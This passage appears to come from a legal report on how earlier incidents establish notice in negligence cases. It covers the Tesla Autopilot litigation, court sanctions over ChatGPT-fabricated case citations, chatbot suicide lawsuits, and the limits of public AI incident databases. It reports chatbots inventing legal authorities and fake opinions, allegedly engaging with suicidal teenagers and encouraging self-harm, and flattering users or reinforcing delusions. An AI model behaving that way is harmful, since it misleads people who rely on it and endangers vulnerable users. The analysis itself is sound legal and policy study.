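The claimants supplied full details of only three crashes. Joshua Brown crashed a 2015 Model S in 2016 while using Autopilot. In Kanagawa, Japan, a Model X was following a slower vehicle. When that vehicle moved aside to avoid an obstruction, the Model X sped up towards a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and several pedestrians. A few months before McGee's crash, a driver named Banner hit a truck that was crossing a highway.

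Tesla argued that these crashes were different because none of the three drivers had been pressing the accelerator, keeping a hand on the wheel or looking away briefly to pick something up, and none had hit a vehicle parked sideways beside the road. Bloom admitted all three crashes anyway in the *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), dated 13 July. The drivers had all been distracted despite Tesla's monitoring system, and this tended to show that Tesla knew the system did not keep drivers attentive. The jury could decide how much the differences mattered. Judge Owen had taken a similar approach to the Texas apartment burglaries, looking at how the harm came about rather than how the incident was classified.

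The claimants also wanted to use two larger groups of crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had analysed 211 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot had hit something in front of it. Tesla had acknowledged the other 18 crashes in its formal answers to the claimants. Bloom excluded all 229 because the claimants had not said which model each car was, what it hit, how Autopilot had changed in the meantime, or which crashes came before McGee's. She accepted that the missing facts might not matter, but she could not tell without them.

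Most AI incident reports would probably fail this test too. A news story about an AI tool that made up a drug dose may give the hospital and the date but not the tool's version, and the reporter may not know whether a doctor checked the note.

### Why the judge changed her mind

The trial began on 14 July. Six days later, in the *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025), Bloom partly reversed her decision. She admitted evidence of the crashes in the NHTSA analysis that had happened before McGee's, but only to show notice. She accepted that, for this purpose, the crashes did not have to be nearly identical to McGee's as long as a substantially similar defect had caused them.

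The claimants relied on conclusions that covered all the crashes instead of filling in the missing details for each one. Tesla had told NHTSA in 2023 that the problem of inattentive drivers applied to every model with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA had likewise found the defect regardless of model, year, hardware or software. Bloom had originally wanted the model and version of each car so that she could tell whether the differences mattered. For the purpose of notice, Tesla and NHTSA had in effect said they did not. She cited an earlier decision about General Motors ignition switches, in which the manufacturer and NHTSA had also identified a common defect.

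Bloom let the claimants show the jury Tesla's answers about the 18 crashes but did not let them add details. Those answers were formal admissions, which settle a point between the parties, so the claimants did not need another source.

This suggests that one statement from a developer or regulator that a fault affects every version can help a claimant more than hundreds of separate entries. If the supplier of the hospital's tool announced that all versions sometimes add doses, the patient would no longer have to prove which version each earlier hospital had used.

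Tesla made its statement four years after the crash, and NHTSA published its analysis in 2024, so neither could have warned anyone in 2019, but both helped show that the earlier crashes had a common cause. The claimants still needed the jury to infer that Tesla knew about those crashes at the time, which is reasonable for a company that collects data from its cars. It would be much less reasonable to infer that a hospital knew about unpublished errors at other hospitals.

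This also limits when claimants can avoid the hearsay rule by offering a report as evidence of notice. The claimants used a 2024 document, which Tesla could not have read in 2019, to show that earlier crashes had happened. That use depends on the document being true. Before the trial, they had argued that NHTSA's reports fell within the hearsay exception for public records. A claimant who used a volunteer database in the same way could not rely on that exception.

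Bloom did not compare the number of crashes with the number of miles driven on Autopilot, and she did not say how many of the 211 came before McGee's. The crashes could therefore show that Tesla had been warned of a danger, but not that Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving.

### Notice after the sale

Product lawsuits often focus on what the manufacturer knew when it made or sold the product. In a footnote to the 20 July order, Bloom pointed out that Tesla could send software updates to cars already on the road and might have changed the driver monitoring at almost any time before the crash. What Tesla learned after McGee bought his car could therefore be relevant. He had owned it for only about three months, but more crashes could have happened in that time.

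The footnote concerns only which evidence is relevant and does not require a manufacturer to update its products. It is also in tension with a Florida statute under which a jury considers the state of the art when the product was made, not when the injury happened. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, relies on that statute. One way to reconcile the footnote and the statute would be to judge the original design by what was technically possible in 2019, and to ask separately whether later crashes should have led Tesla to warn drivers or restrict Autopilot.

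If other courts follow the footnote, it will matter a great deal to AI developers, who often change a product after customers start using it. A developer that can switch off a feature for every customer overnight cannot easily argue that a report came too late because it came after the sale.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). The company has since settled several other cases and retired the Autopilot name, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash*.

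Tesla (2025) asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued, among other things, that the jury should not have heard about dissimilar accidents and that none of the crashes at trial involved a driver who was pressing the accelerator while looking away from the road. It also said it had taken steps against misuse, such as a 2016 rule that disabled Autopilot after three warnings. Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

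Tesla's strongest precedent on punitive damages arose from one of the crashes that helped to show notice. Banner's estate had sued separately, and in *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025) a Florida appeals court refused to let it seek punitive damages. The estate had pointed to numerous earlier incidents, but the court held that the estate could not show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that Autopilot was likely to cause death or serious injury. Bloom considered the case different because the court there seemed to have no evidence of what Tesla knew. Tesla replied that the estate had already gathered its evidence, including evidence that Tesla knew of a similar crash.

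Florida allows punitive damages only when the claimant proves intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence. A set of reports might require a company to take more care without coming close to proving that it consciously disregarded people's lives. A hospital that read a report about its AI tool and responded with a weak precaution could be negligent without being liable for punitive damages.

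Tesla's appeal is before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. They say the verdict punishes Tesla for including a safety feature, because a car with no driver assistance would have exposed the company to less liability. They also warn that jurors tend to judge old designs by what has since become normal. That concern is fair, and Lord Justice Denning shared it when he refused to judge a 1947 accident by what was known in 1954. Limiting the evidence to crashes before McGee's partly addresses it, although the finding that those crashes shared a defect came later.

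The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, opposes only the punitive damages. It says Tesla followed industry standards and tried to reduce misuse, and that the driver was mainly to blame. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the verdict stands, they want the court to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million. Bloom based the limit on the full $129 million in losses, which allowed a much larger award.

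The Chamber's and the Foundation's briefs do not challenge the use of the earlier crashes, so the appeals court may be able to decide the case without saying much about that use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Even if Tesla loses, other judges do not have to follow Bloom's two orders, because they are the decisions of one trial judge.

### Reports that the law keeps from juries

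The jury never saw the federal safety recommendations that may have been the clearest warning to Tesla. After studying Brown's crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, advised six carmakers to restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to tell whether drivers were paying attention. The claimants blamed the crash in Key Largo on the same two problems that these recommendations addressed. Tesla did not reply to the NTSB, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

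A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), keeps NTSB board reports out of lawsuits for damages arising from "a matter mentioned in the report". The claimants argued that the statute covered only lawsuits about the accident the board had investigated, so a report about Brown's crash could be used in a lawsuit about McGee's. Bloom disagreed because "matter" could also mean the alleged defect. Other courts had also excluded board reports about accidents other than the one being litigated. She also applied the bar to the board's safety recommendations.

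The rule exists because the board's job is to prevent future accidents. If its conclusions could decide who pays for past ones, companies and victims would have a strong motive to influence them, and the board would have to word them with lawsuits in mind, when Congress wanted it to speak freely. The rule does not cover the factual reports of individual investigators, so the claimants could still use those to describe Brown's crash. It also does not cover NHTSA's reports.

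The rule put the claimants at a disadvantage, because a letter that tells a company what is wrong and how to fix it is better evidence of notice than a long list of crashes. After the trial, Tesla cited the exclusion of the board's conclusions as one reason why the claimants could not prove that it deserved punishment. The rule might still be justified if it leads to franker investigations. Any new AI investigation board would also have to choose whether to keep its conclusions out of evidence.

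Medical devices have a narrower rule. Hospitals and nursing homes must report certain deaths and serious injuries involving devices. Under 21 U.S.C. 360i(b)(3), private parties cannot use those reports in a civil lawsuit unless whoever made the report knew it contained false information. The rule also protects reports by their staff and by doctors who report voluntarily.

If the AI tool counts as a medical device, a report by another hospital may be the most relevant warning an injured patient can point to, but the statute appears to keep it out of court. The protection does not cover reports by manufacturers, which must file their own when they learn of a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. The patient may therefore find the same event in MAUDE in a manufacturer's report that the jury can see. A tool that only writes up consultations may not count as a medical device,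 in which case neither the reporting duty nor the protection applies.

Under a separate regulation, 21 CFR 803.16, filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm. This makes a report weak evidence of causation, but it can still show that the company knew about the event when it filed.

A similar protection covers safety information that road authorities collect to qualify for certain federal funding. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died at a junction in Washington State asked the county for its records of earlier crashes there. The US Supreme Court upheld the protection but interpreted it narrowly. The protection covered information the county had gathered for the funding programme, but not accident reports the sheriff had collected for ordinary police work, which a claimant could still get from the sheriff. This seems a sensible compromise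 for AI too, because an organisation could study its own failures candidly and claimants could still get the original evidence.

### Does telling a regulator warn anyone?

Some patients have argued that a manufacturer caused their injuries by not reporting earlier injuries to the US Food and Drug Administration. The argument became popular because federal law blocks many state claims about devices that the agency has approved. To succeed, a patient has to show that a report would have changed their own treatment.

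Richard Stengel became paraplegic after doctors implanted a Medtronic pump that delivered pain medication to his spine. He and his wife alleged that Medtronic had learned of the danger but failed to report it to the Food and Drug Administration. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let them bring this claim under Arizona law. Judge Watford wrote in a separate opinion that they would still have to prove that, if Medtronic had reported the danger, the information would have reached Stengel's doctors in time to prevent the injury.

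Arizona's own Supreme Court disagreed in *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), a case about an insulin pump. It held that a manufacturer ordinarily warns people by telling the patient or the patient's doctor. Because the FDA had no obligation to pass reports on to patients, reporting to the FDA was not the same as warning them. State courts have the final say on state law, so *Conklin* is the better guide to Arizona law. Connecticut's Supreme Court later allowed a claim for failure to report in *Glover v. Bausch & Lomb* (2022), so whether such a claim can proceed depends on the state.

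Both approaches have awkward consequences for hospitals. The Stengels had to prove that reports in a public database would have reached a patient's doctors. If that is true, doctors must be reading the database or hearing about it from someone who does, and a hospital that ignored it would struggle to argue that nobody could expect it to look. *Conklin* helps the hospital on that point, because a court that does not see a report to the agency as a warning may hesitate to treat a MAUDE entry as notice to every doctor in the country. But *Conklin* also suggests that a hospital does not warn its own patients by reporting a fault to a regulator.

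### How much a few reports can prove

Companies often dismiss early reports because there are too few for a statistical test. The US Supreme Court rejected a strict rule allowing this in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy applied inside the nose. Investors said the company had misled them by predicting strong sales while it knew of reports that users had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx replied that the reports did not matter because they were not statistically significant, meaning there was too little evidence to rule out chance in the usual way.

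The court unanimously disagreed. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so investors might reasonably care about it too. According to the investors, three medical professionals or researchers had told Matrixx about more than ten patients, and there was a plausible biological explanation. But the court also held that the mere existence of reports was not enough, since people who take a medicine will sometimes fall ill for other reasons. It looked instead to the source, content and context of the reports.

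*Matrixx* concerned what a company must tell investors, not the care it owes customers, and the court decided only whether the lawsuit could continue. Its reasoning still fits notice well. Suppose three pharmacists separately report that an AI tool has added a dose, and each has kept the recording of the consultation. A hospital would have good reason to act on those reports, even if nobody knows how many notes the tool has written, and much less reason to act on fifty anonymous complaints that "the AI gets things wrong".

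### From manufacturers to hospitals, shops and law firms

Most of the defendants in these cases made the product, so they were well placed to hear about earlier failures. A patient who sues a hospital still has to prove that the hospital received the report or should have found it, and the rules about hearsay and similarity don't help the patient prove either.

The looser test of similarity does apply to operators as well as to manufacturers. Some of the decisions Bloom relied on came from passengers' lawsuits against cruise lines, which were sued as operators of ships, not as makers of a product. If a cruise line can learn about a danger from an earlier accident that was not identical, a hospital can too.

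A deployer's own records may be the best evidence against it. In the three months McGee owned his car, it recorded 23 "strikeouts", which happen when Autopilot shuts off because the driver keeps ignoring its warnings. McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. A hospital's software might show that a doctor regularly approves a four-page AI note within three seconds of opening it. A patient's lawyer would not need a public database to argue that the hospital knew its doctors were not checking the notes, and the hospital could hardly object that the incidents happened somewhere else.

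Getting those records may be difficult. Electrek reported that Bloom penalised Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist. Public reports are useful partly because claimants can read them before suing and learn what to ask for. If a MAUDE report mentions that the supplier emailed all its customers in March about added doses, the patient's lawyer can ask the hospital for that email and any record of who opened it and what they did next.

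## Chatbot hazards that courts now treat as known

Judges have written more about invented precedents than about any other AI failure. A lawyer asks a chatbot for supporting cases, the chatbot supplies a plausible name, citation and quotation for a case that does not exist, and the lawyer cites it in a filing without checking. Courts have dealt with this so often since 2023 that their rulings show how their expectations of AI users change as incidents accumulate. Most of the rulings punish lawyers rather than compensate clients, so they are a limited guide for a hospital or a shop.

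### From surprise to "well known"

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer said he had trusted the tool without understanding how it worked, according to *Federal Court*, a column on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog. That was still believable in June 2023, but Judge Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they stood by the cases when challenged and produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

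In a claim brought in London in 2024, a barrister acting for a man who needed housing cited a nonexistent case, *El Gendi*, under a reference number that belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Almost two years after *Mata*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, wrote that the risks of using AI for legal research "are now well known". She listed earlier warnings to lawyers from the barristers' regulator in October 2023, the solicitors' regulator in November 2023 and the Bar Council in January 2024. There were no such repeated professional warnings in *Roe* and *Crawford*.

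Sharp also extended responsibility beyond the person who used the chatbot to heads of chambers and managing partners. She said they must now take practical measures to make sure their lawyers check AI research, and that courts would ask in future cases whether they had.

*Johnson v. Dunn* (Northern District of Alabama, 2025) is the clearest example of earlier incidents making a lawyer's position worse. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons. He used ChatGPT to find support for two routine motions and added five false citations without checking any of them. The usual rule on signed court papers did not cover these motions, so Judge Anna Manasco had to find bad faith or something equivalent to sanction him. She found that his conduct met that standard, partly because federal courts had repeatedly warned about fake citations and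 his own firm had warned him too, which made him extremely reckless rather than just careless.

Two colleagues who did not know that Reeves had used AI received the same punishment. Their knowledge of chatbots did not matter to Manasco, who sanctioned them because their names were on motions that they had made no effort to check.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal published its opinion as a warning about fabricated AI citations because, it observed, no California court had addressed the problem, though courts elsewhere and the press had discussed it widely. The court told lawyers to personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source.

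By 2026 judges were rejecting ignorance as an excuse. Justice Linda Kevins (2026), in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C*, a New York trial ruling, presumed that lawyers had been "forewarned" since *Mata*. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote for a federal appeals court that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". In July, in *Ledoux v. Outliers*, a lawyer who had trusted two consumer AI tools gave a federal judge in Tacoma much the same explanation as in *Mata*. The judge called her "blind trust" unfounded. NWSidebar remarked that such cases are by now well publicised.

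Whether the hazard was known mattered less in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). Two immigration lawyers had filed briefs citing nonexistent cases and then told the court that the errors were typographical. The judges said that for most of the violations, it was irrelevant whether anyone at the firm had used AI or knew that it made mistakes. A lawyer who signs and files a false citation breaks the rules even if the lawyer invented it without AI. Knowledge mattered only to the duty to be truthful with the court, and the judges suggested in a footnote that using a tool known to be unreliable, without checking its output, might count as knowingly misquoting a case.

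### The database that judges cite

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of these decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it is more reliable than a collection of news stories. But it includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI, and it leaves out fake citations that no court has discussed.

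The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded it. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases. Vaquill counted those involving lawyers by year:

| Year | US cases involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October | 361 |

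Elrod cited the database in February 2026 for its count of American cases attributed to lawyers, which then stood at 239. Kevins also cited it. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* recounts that the judge in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon, remarked that there were now enough cases for a website devoted to them.

These judges used the database to show how common the problem had become, and none criticised a lawyer for failing to read it. Elrod pointed to news stories, training sessions, articles and earlier rulings as the warnings that lawyers had ignored. In a case against a hospital, a long list of errors by AI note-taking tools could similarly help persuade a judge that the hazard was common knowledge, even if no reasonable hospital would have searched the list.

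These judges also cited the database without the arguments over hearsay and similarity that took up much of the Tesla case. They were describing the background to a problem, not proving that a particular earlier incident had happened. An injured patient probably could not cite the database as freely to a jury.

The database would be poor evidence about a particular product, because only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name the tool, by Vaquill's count. The courts did not need that detail because they treated the hazard as common to generative AI. Their reasoning is closer to the flaming rat case than to the museum case, where general awareness of litter was not notice of one piece of paper. This approach is easier to justify because the same precaution, looking up the case and reading it, works for every tool.

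Other public records can take longer to appear. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the *LNU* incident to October 2025, when the judges questioned one of the lawyers about the citations, but did not add an entry until July 2026, a month after the order punishing the lawyers.

### How often the tools are wrong

A count of court decisions does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or how many fakes went unnoticed. The Ninth Circuit therefore also relied on a 2024 experiment in which Magesh and colleagues put a representative set of legal questions to specialist research tools. Hallucinations in the study included both nonexistent cases and real cases that did not support the answer. The judges wrote that Westlaw's tool hallucinated in 17% of its answers and the Lexis tool in 33%, but the study reported these figures the other way round, as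 did a New York court committee quoted by Kevins.

Even at the lower figure, the Hand comparison clearly favors checking. If one answer in six contains an error, a lawyer who relies on ten unchecked answers should expect one or two to be wrong, and looking up each case takes minutes. The tools have changed substantially since 2024, so these percentages should not be applied to current ones. But a deployer would learn more about the probability of harm from a recent test of this kind than from another hundred entries in an incident database.

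### Whether earlier cases raised the penalties

Manasco said that they did. She surveyed earlier decisions, found fines mostly between $500 and $5,000, and concluded that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many cases to cite. She meant her sanctions to deter other lawyers as well as these three. Using earlier incidents to justify deterrence is different from using them to prove what Reeves knew, and it would not normally help a negligence claimant, because damages in negligence are supposed to match the injury.

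In most of the other rulings, the lawyers' conduct after someone noticed the fakes had more influence on the penalty.

| Case | Penalty | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (June 2023) | $5,000 | Unchecked citations; standing by them when challenged |
| *Johnson* (July 2025) | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral to licensing bodies | Extreme carelessness despite warnings; earlier fines had not deterred others |
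| *Noland* (2025) | $10,000, with the order sent to the disciplinary body | Not reading the cases cited |
| *Couvrette* (December 2025) | Claims dismissed, $15,500 fine, opponents' legal fees | Fakes in three briefs; no remorse; a client's apparent involvement |
| *Cassata* (January 2026) | $1,000 each for two lawyers; $8,000 in fees from their firm | Unchecked citations, poor supervision, incomplete explanations |
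| *Fletcher* (February 2026) | $2,500 | Unchecked citations and evasive answers |
| *LNU* (June 2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension | Repeated false statements to the court |
| *Ledoux* (July 2026) | $3,000 and a duty to certify later filings | Unchecked citations and slow correction |

The fines in *Fletcher* and *Ledoux* were lower than the one in *Mata*, despite three years of publicity. Vaquill put the median payment in American cases involving lawyers at $3,000, which includes both fines and fee awards. The most severe penalties, however, have become harsher. In June 2026, a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had filed invented citations, and barred two of them from her district for two years. The law firm Steptoe sees this as part of a move towards harsher sanctions because modest fines did not slow the spread of invented citations.

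New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reported that England's High Court likewise said a public reprimand would rarely be enough, although it did not start contempt proceedings against the two lawyers before it. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?*, however, questions whether severe public sanctions that can damage a career are the right response to this kind of error.

### What the rulings can tell a negligence court

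The duty to check citations is much older than chatbots. American lawyers who signed a federal court filing already certified that they had made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The Fifth Circuit, Elrod's court, considered a special rule for AI and decided that the existing rules were enough. The accumulated incidents took away an excuse for neglecting the duty, and in England they were part of the background to a new demand on the people who run law firms. A hospital has no equally specific rule about AI-written notes, so a patient's case would have to rely more on earlier incidents.

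Sanctions also protect the court, whereas negligence law compensates someone who has suffered a loss. Sanctions can be harder to impose, because Sharp held that negligence is not enough for contempt, which requires knowledge that the material is false or a lack of honest belief in it. But they do not require proof of injury. When Butler Snow argued that real cases supported the points for which Reeves had cited fake ones, Manasco called that pure luck and refused to reduce the penalty.

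That luck could defeat a client's negligence claim, because the fake citations may not have harmed the client if the argument was legally sound and the judge accepted corrected papers. The client in *Couvrette* whose claims were dismissed could show an obvious loss, but apparently helped to produce the fakes. Still, the Bar Council's guidance, which Sharp quoted, warned barristers that careless use of AI could lead to professional negligence claims.

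The cases are more useful on what an organisation should do once it knows about a hazard. Butler Snow had emailed all its lawyers about invented citations in June 2023 and required written permission and full checks before anyone used a chatbot for research. Manasco released the firm without sanction because it had acted reasonably, even though its precautions had failed. In *Cassata*, the firm's handbook also had rules on AI, but the supervising lawyer admitted he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff". Kevins held that the lawyer could not properly supervise a junior colleague who had access to an AI research tool, and penalised him and the firm. The lawyers in *LNU* said their firm banned AI, but they did not normally check the citations their unlicensed brief writers supplied, and the ban did not help them.

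A hospital in the same position would need evidence that doctors review AI notes and someone who understands the tool, in addition to a policy requiring the reviews.

### Why the number of cases kept rising

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called naive his initial assumption that publicity about *Mata* would keep lawyers from making the same mistake. Charlotin's count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

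Some of that growth may come from better detection. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, and a judge who finds a fake is more likely to write about it. eDiscovery Today doubts this explanation because better detection should also have uncovered many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But courts have little reason to recheck briefs in finished lawsuits, so old fakes could easily remain undiscovered. Lawyers' use of AI also grew, and without knowing how many AI-assisted briefs they filed each year, we cannot tell whether the average user became more careful.

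The rise shows that publicity did not stop the problem. The finding that lawyers were on notice still holds, because a hazard can be common knowledge while many people ignore it. A careless lawyer also could not use the fact that hundreds of others had done the same as a defence, for the reason Hand gave in *The T.J. Hooper*. But even lawyers, who have a professional duty to keep up and can check a citation in minutes, did not reliably change their habits, which suggests that a public database may not prevent accidents by itself.

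### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Lawsuits over suicides are closer to ordinary negligence, and the dispute is mainly over what the developer knew. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. That October, she sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google. To show that they knew of the danger, she relied on research and internal warnings rather than a list of earlier deaths. She alleged that Google's researchers had warned about people becoming attached to humanlike chatbots, and that Google had declined to release an earlier chatbot by the engineers who later built Character.AI because of safety concerns.

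In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed, including the negligence claim. At that stage she had to assume the allegations were true, so she did not decide what the companies had known. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle the case and others brought by families in several other states, and no jury considered the question.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while ChatGPT went on talking to him. If that is right, the company had information about Adam himself, and his parents do not need earlier incidents to prove notice. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use. Seven more lawsuits followed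 in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI had released a model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously inclined to agree with users.

Garcia's lawsuit had been public for six months when Adam Raine died, so his parents could argue that every developer of a conversational chatbot had heard of the danger by then. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado had died in November 2023, before Garcia's son, but her family did not sue until September 2025. In 2024, other companies could not have learned of the danger from her death, although Character Technologies may have had records of her conversations.

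### Letters from attorneys general

When a public official writes to a company about a hazard, there is little need to argue about whether the company should have found a report of it. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to leading AI companies about chatbots harming children. In December, 42 of them wrote again about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. Their second letter described deaths linked to chatbots and asked for specific safeguards, including procedures for recording and reporting such incidents, similar to the ones companies already use for security breaches.

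A company that received such a letter has actual notice of the hazard it describes. The company can dispute that a chatbot caused any of the deaths, which the letter does not prove, but it would struggle to explain why it did not investigate. The letters went to developers, not to the schools, clinics and shops that use their products, so those deployers would have only constructive notice, based on the press coverage. The argument for constructive notice would be strongest against an organisation that offers teenagers a chatbot for emotional support, because the letters concern almost exactly that use, and much weaker against a shop whose chatbot answers delivery questions.

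## What public AI incident records contain and leave out

A clinic or shop that never receives an official letter about its AI system could still look the system up in the three main open records of AI failures. All three draw mostly on the news, so the results would depend largely on what journalists had covered.

### The three main records

The AI Incident Database, run by the US non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether to accept it. Few people contribute regularly. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents on record in May 2024. By mid-November 2026, incident numbering had reached 1828.

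The editors put all the reports about one event under a single incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) added two categories. An "issue" is a risk that has not yet caused any known harm. A "variant" is an incident that involves the same system and causes as one already listed, and similar harms. With variants, the editors don't have to investigate every repetition of a common error, but one incident number may stand for thousands of events.

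AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them. It includes disputes in which nobody was injured, such as complaints that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' pictures. When Agarwal and Nene compared the two records, only AIAAIC had fields for a system's purpose, sector and country, but only premium members could see its data on harms. It had 905 entries in May 2024, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on 1,478.

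The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is by far the largest record, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards listed in early December 2026. It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and irrelevant material. The listed hazards included Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and a talk the Greek prime minister gave to students about deepfakes. The monitor also classed a story about AI replacing a company's developers as an incident, even though its explanation described the information as "unverified and anonymous". A court is unlikely to treat a speech as notice of a fault in a hospital's software, so the total has little bearing on negligence.

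### How a failure reaches the record

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a series of filters that an event must pass through to reach a database. Suppose the hospital's AI tool mistakenly adds a dose to a patient's notes and a nurse gives it. Someone has to notice the mistake, trace it to the tool rather than blame the doctor who signed the note, and write it down. Then someone has to tell a journalist, the journalist has to decide it is worth a story, and a contributor or a computer program has to pick the story up. Most such mistakes would probably be filtered out well before the last step.

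Public AI incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with the harm done by a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with what companies had told investors, also warns that these databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

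Editors' interests also affect which incidents enter the records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 new entries between May and July 2026. They included a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton, the lead editor, had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

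*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, describes a bias in public incident records that may grow. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists may stop covering failures that have become routine, and the second effect is probably much stronger, according to the paper. This is a problem for anyone relying on the records as notice, because a mistake that happens in every hospital every week may be less newsworthy than one that happened once.

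### Why the counts mislead

Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor produced 77 matches for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left only three cases. Some duplicates arise because the monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an article published a week later can become a new incident. The AI Incident Database produced 12 matches: six individual cases, three safety tests and three broader accounts.

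Combining the records makes the problem worse. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* analysed 9,705 entries from all three without removing overlaps, so a single event may appear several times.

Even an accurate count of incidents would not show how often AI use leads to harm, because it omits the total number of uses. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of US conversations with harmful chatbot responses of this kind rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the number in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share with harmful responses therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, even though their number grew. These figures are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's data to every company's chatbots.

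The figures for self-driving vehicles are firmer. Companies reported 537 relevant US crashes to the road safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the vehicles drove so much further that the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. A judge who saw only the crash counts might conclude that P, the probability of harm in the Hand formula, had nearly doubled.

### What the editors cannot find out

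*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents. The reports often lacked basic facts about the system involved. Sometimes the developer had the information but had not published it, and sometimes nobody had it because the logs were inadequate or lost. Several crashes of the same car model could look identical because the reports contained no technical details to tell them apart.

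Cause was even harder to establish. To say that an AI system caused an injury, an editor has to judge that the injury would not have happened without it, which a claimant also has to prove in a negligence case. Editors working from news stories can seldom make that judgment. Even people applying the same written definitions of harm disagreed about how to classify an incident.

Companies rarely supply the information missing from public incident records. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports as official responses from a developer or deployer, but 97% of these did not meet the database's definition. Many recorded statements by victims or politicians, or a comment that a journalist had obtained. The few that met the definition promised improvement without explaining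 what the company had learned or would change.

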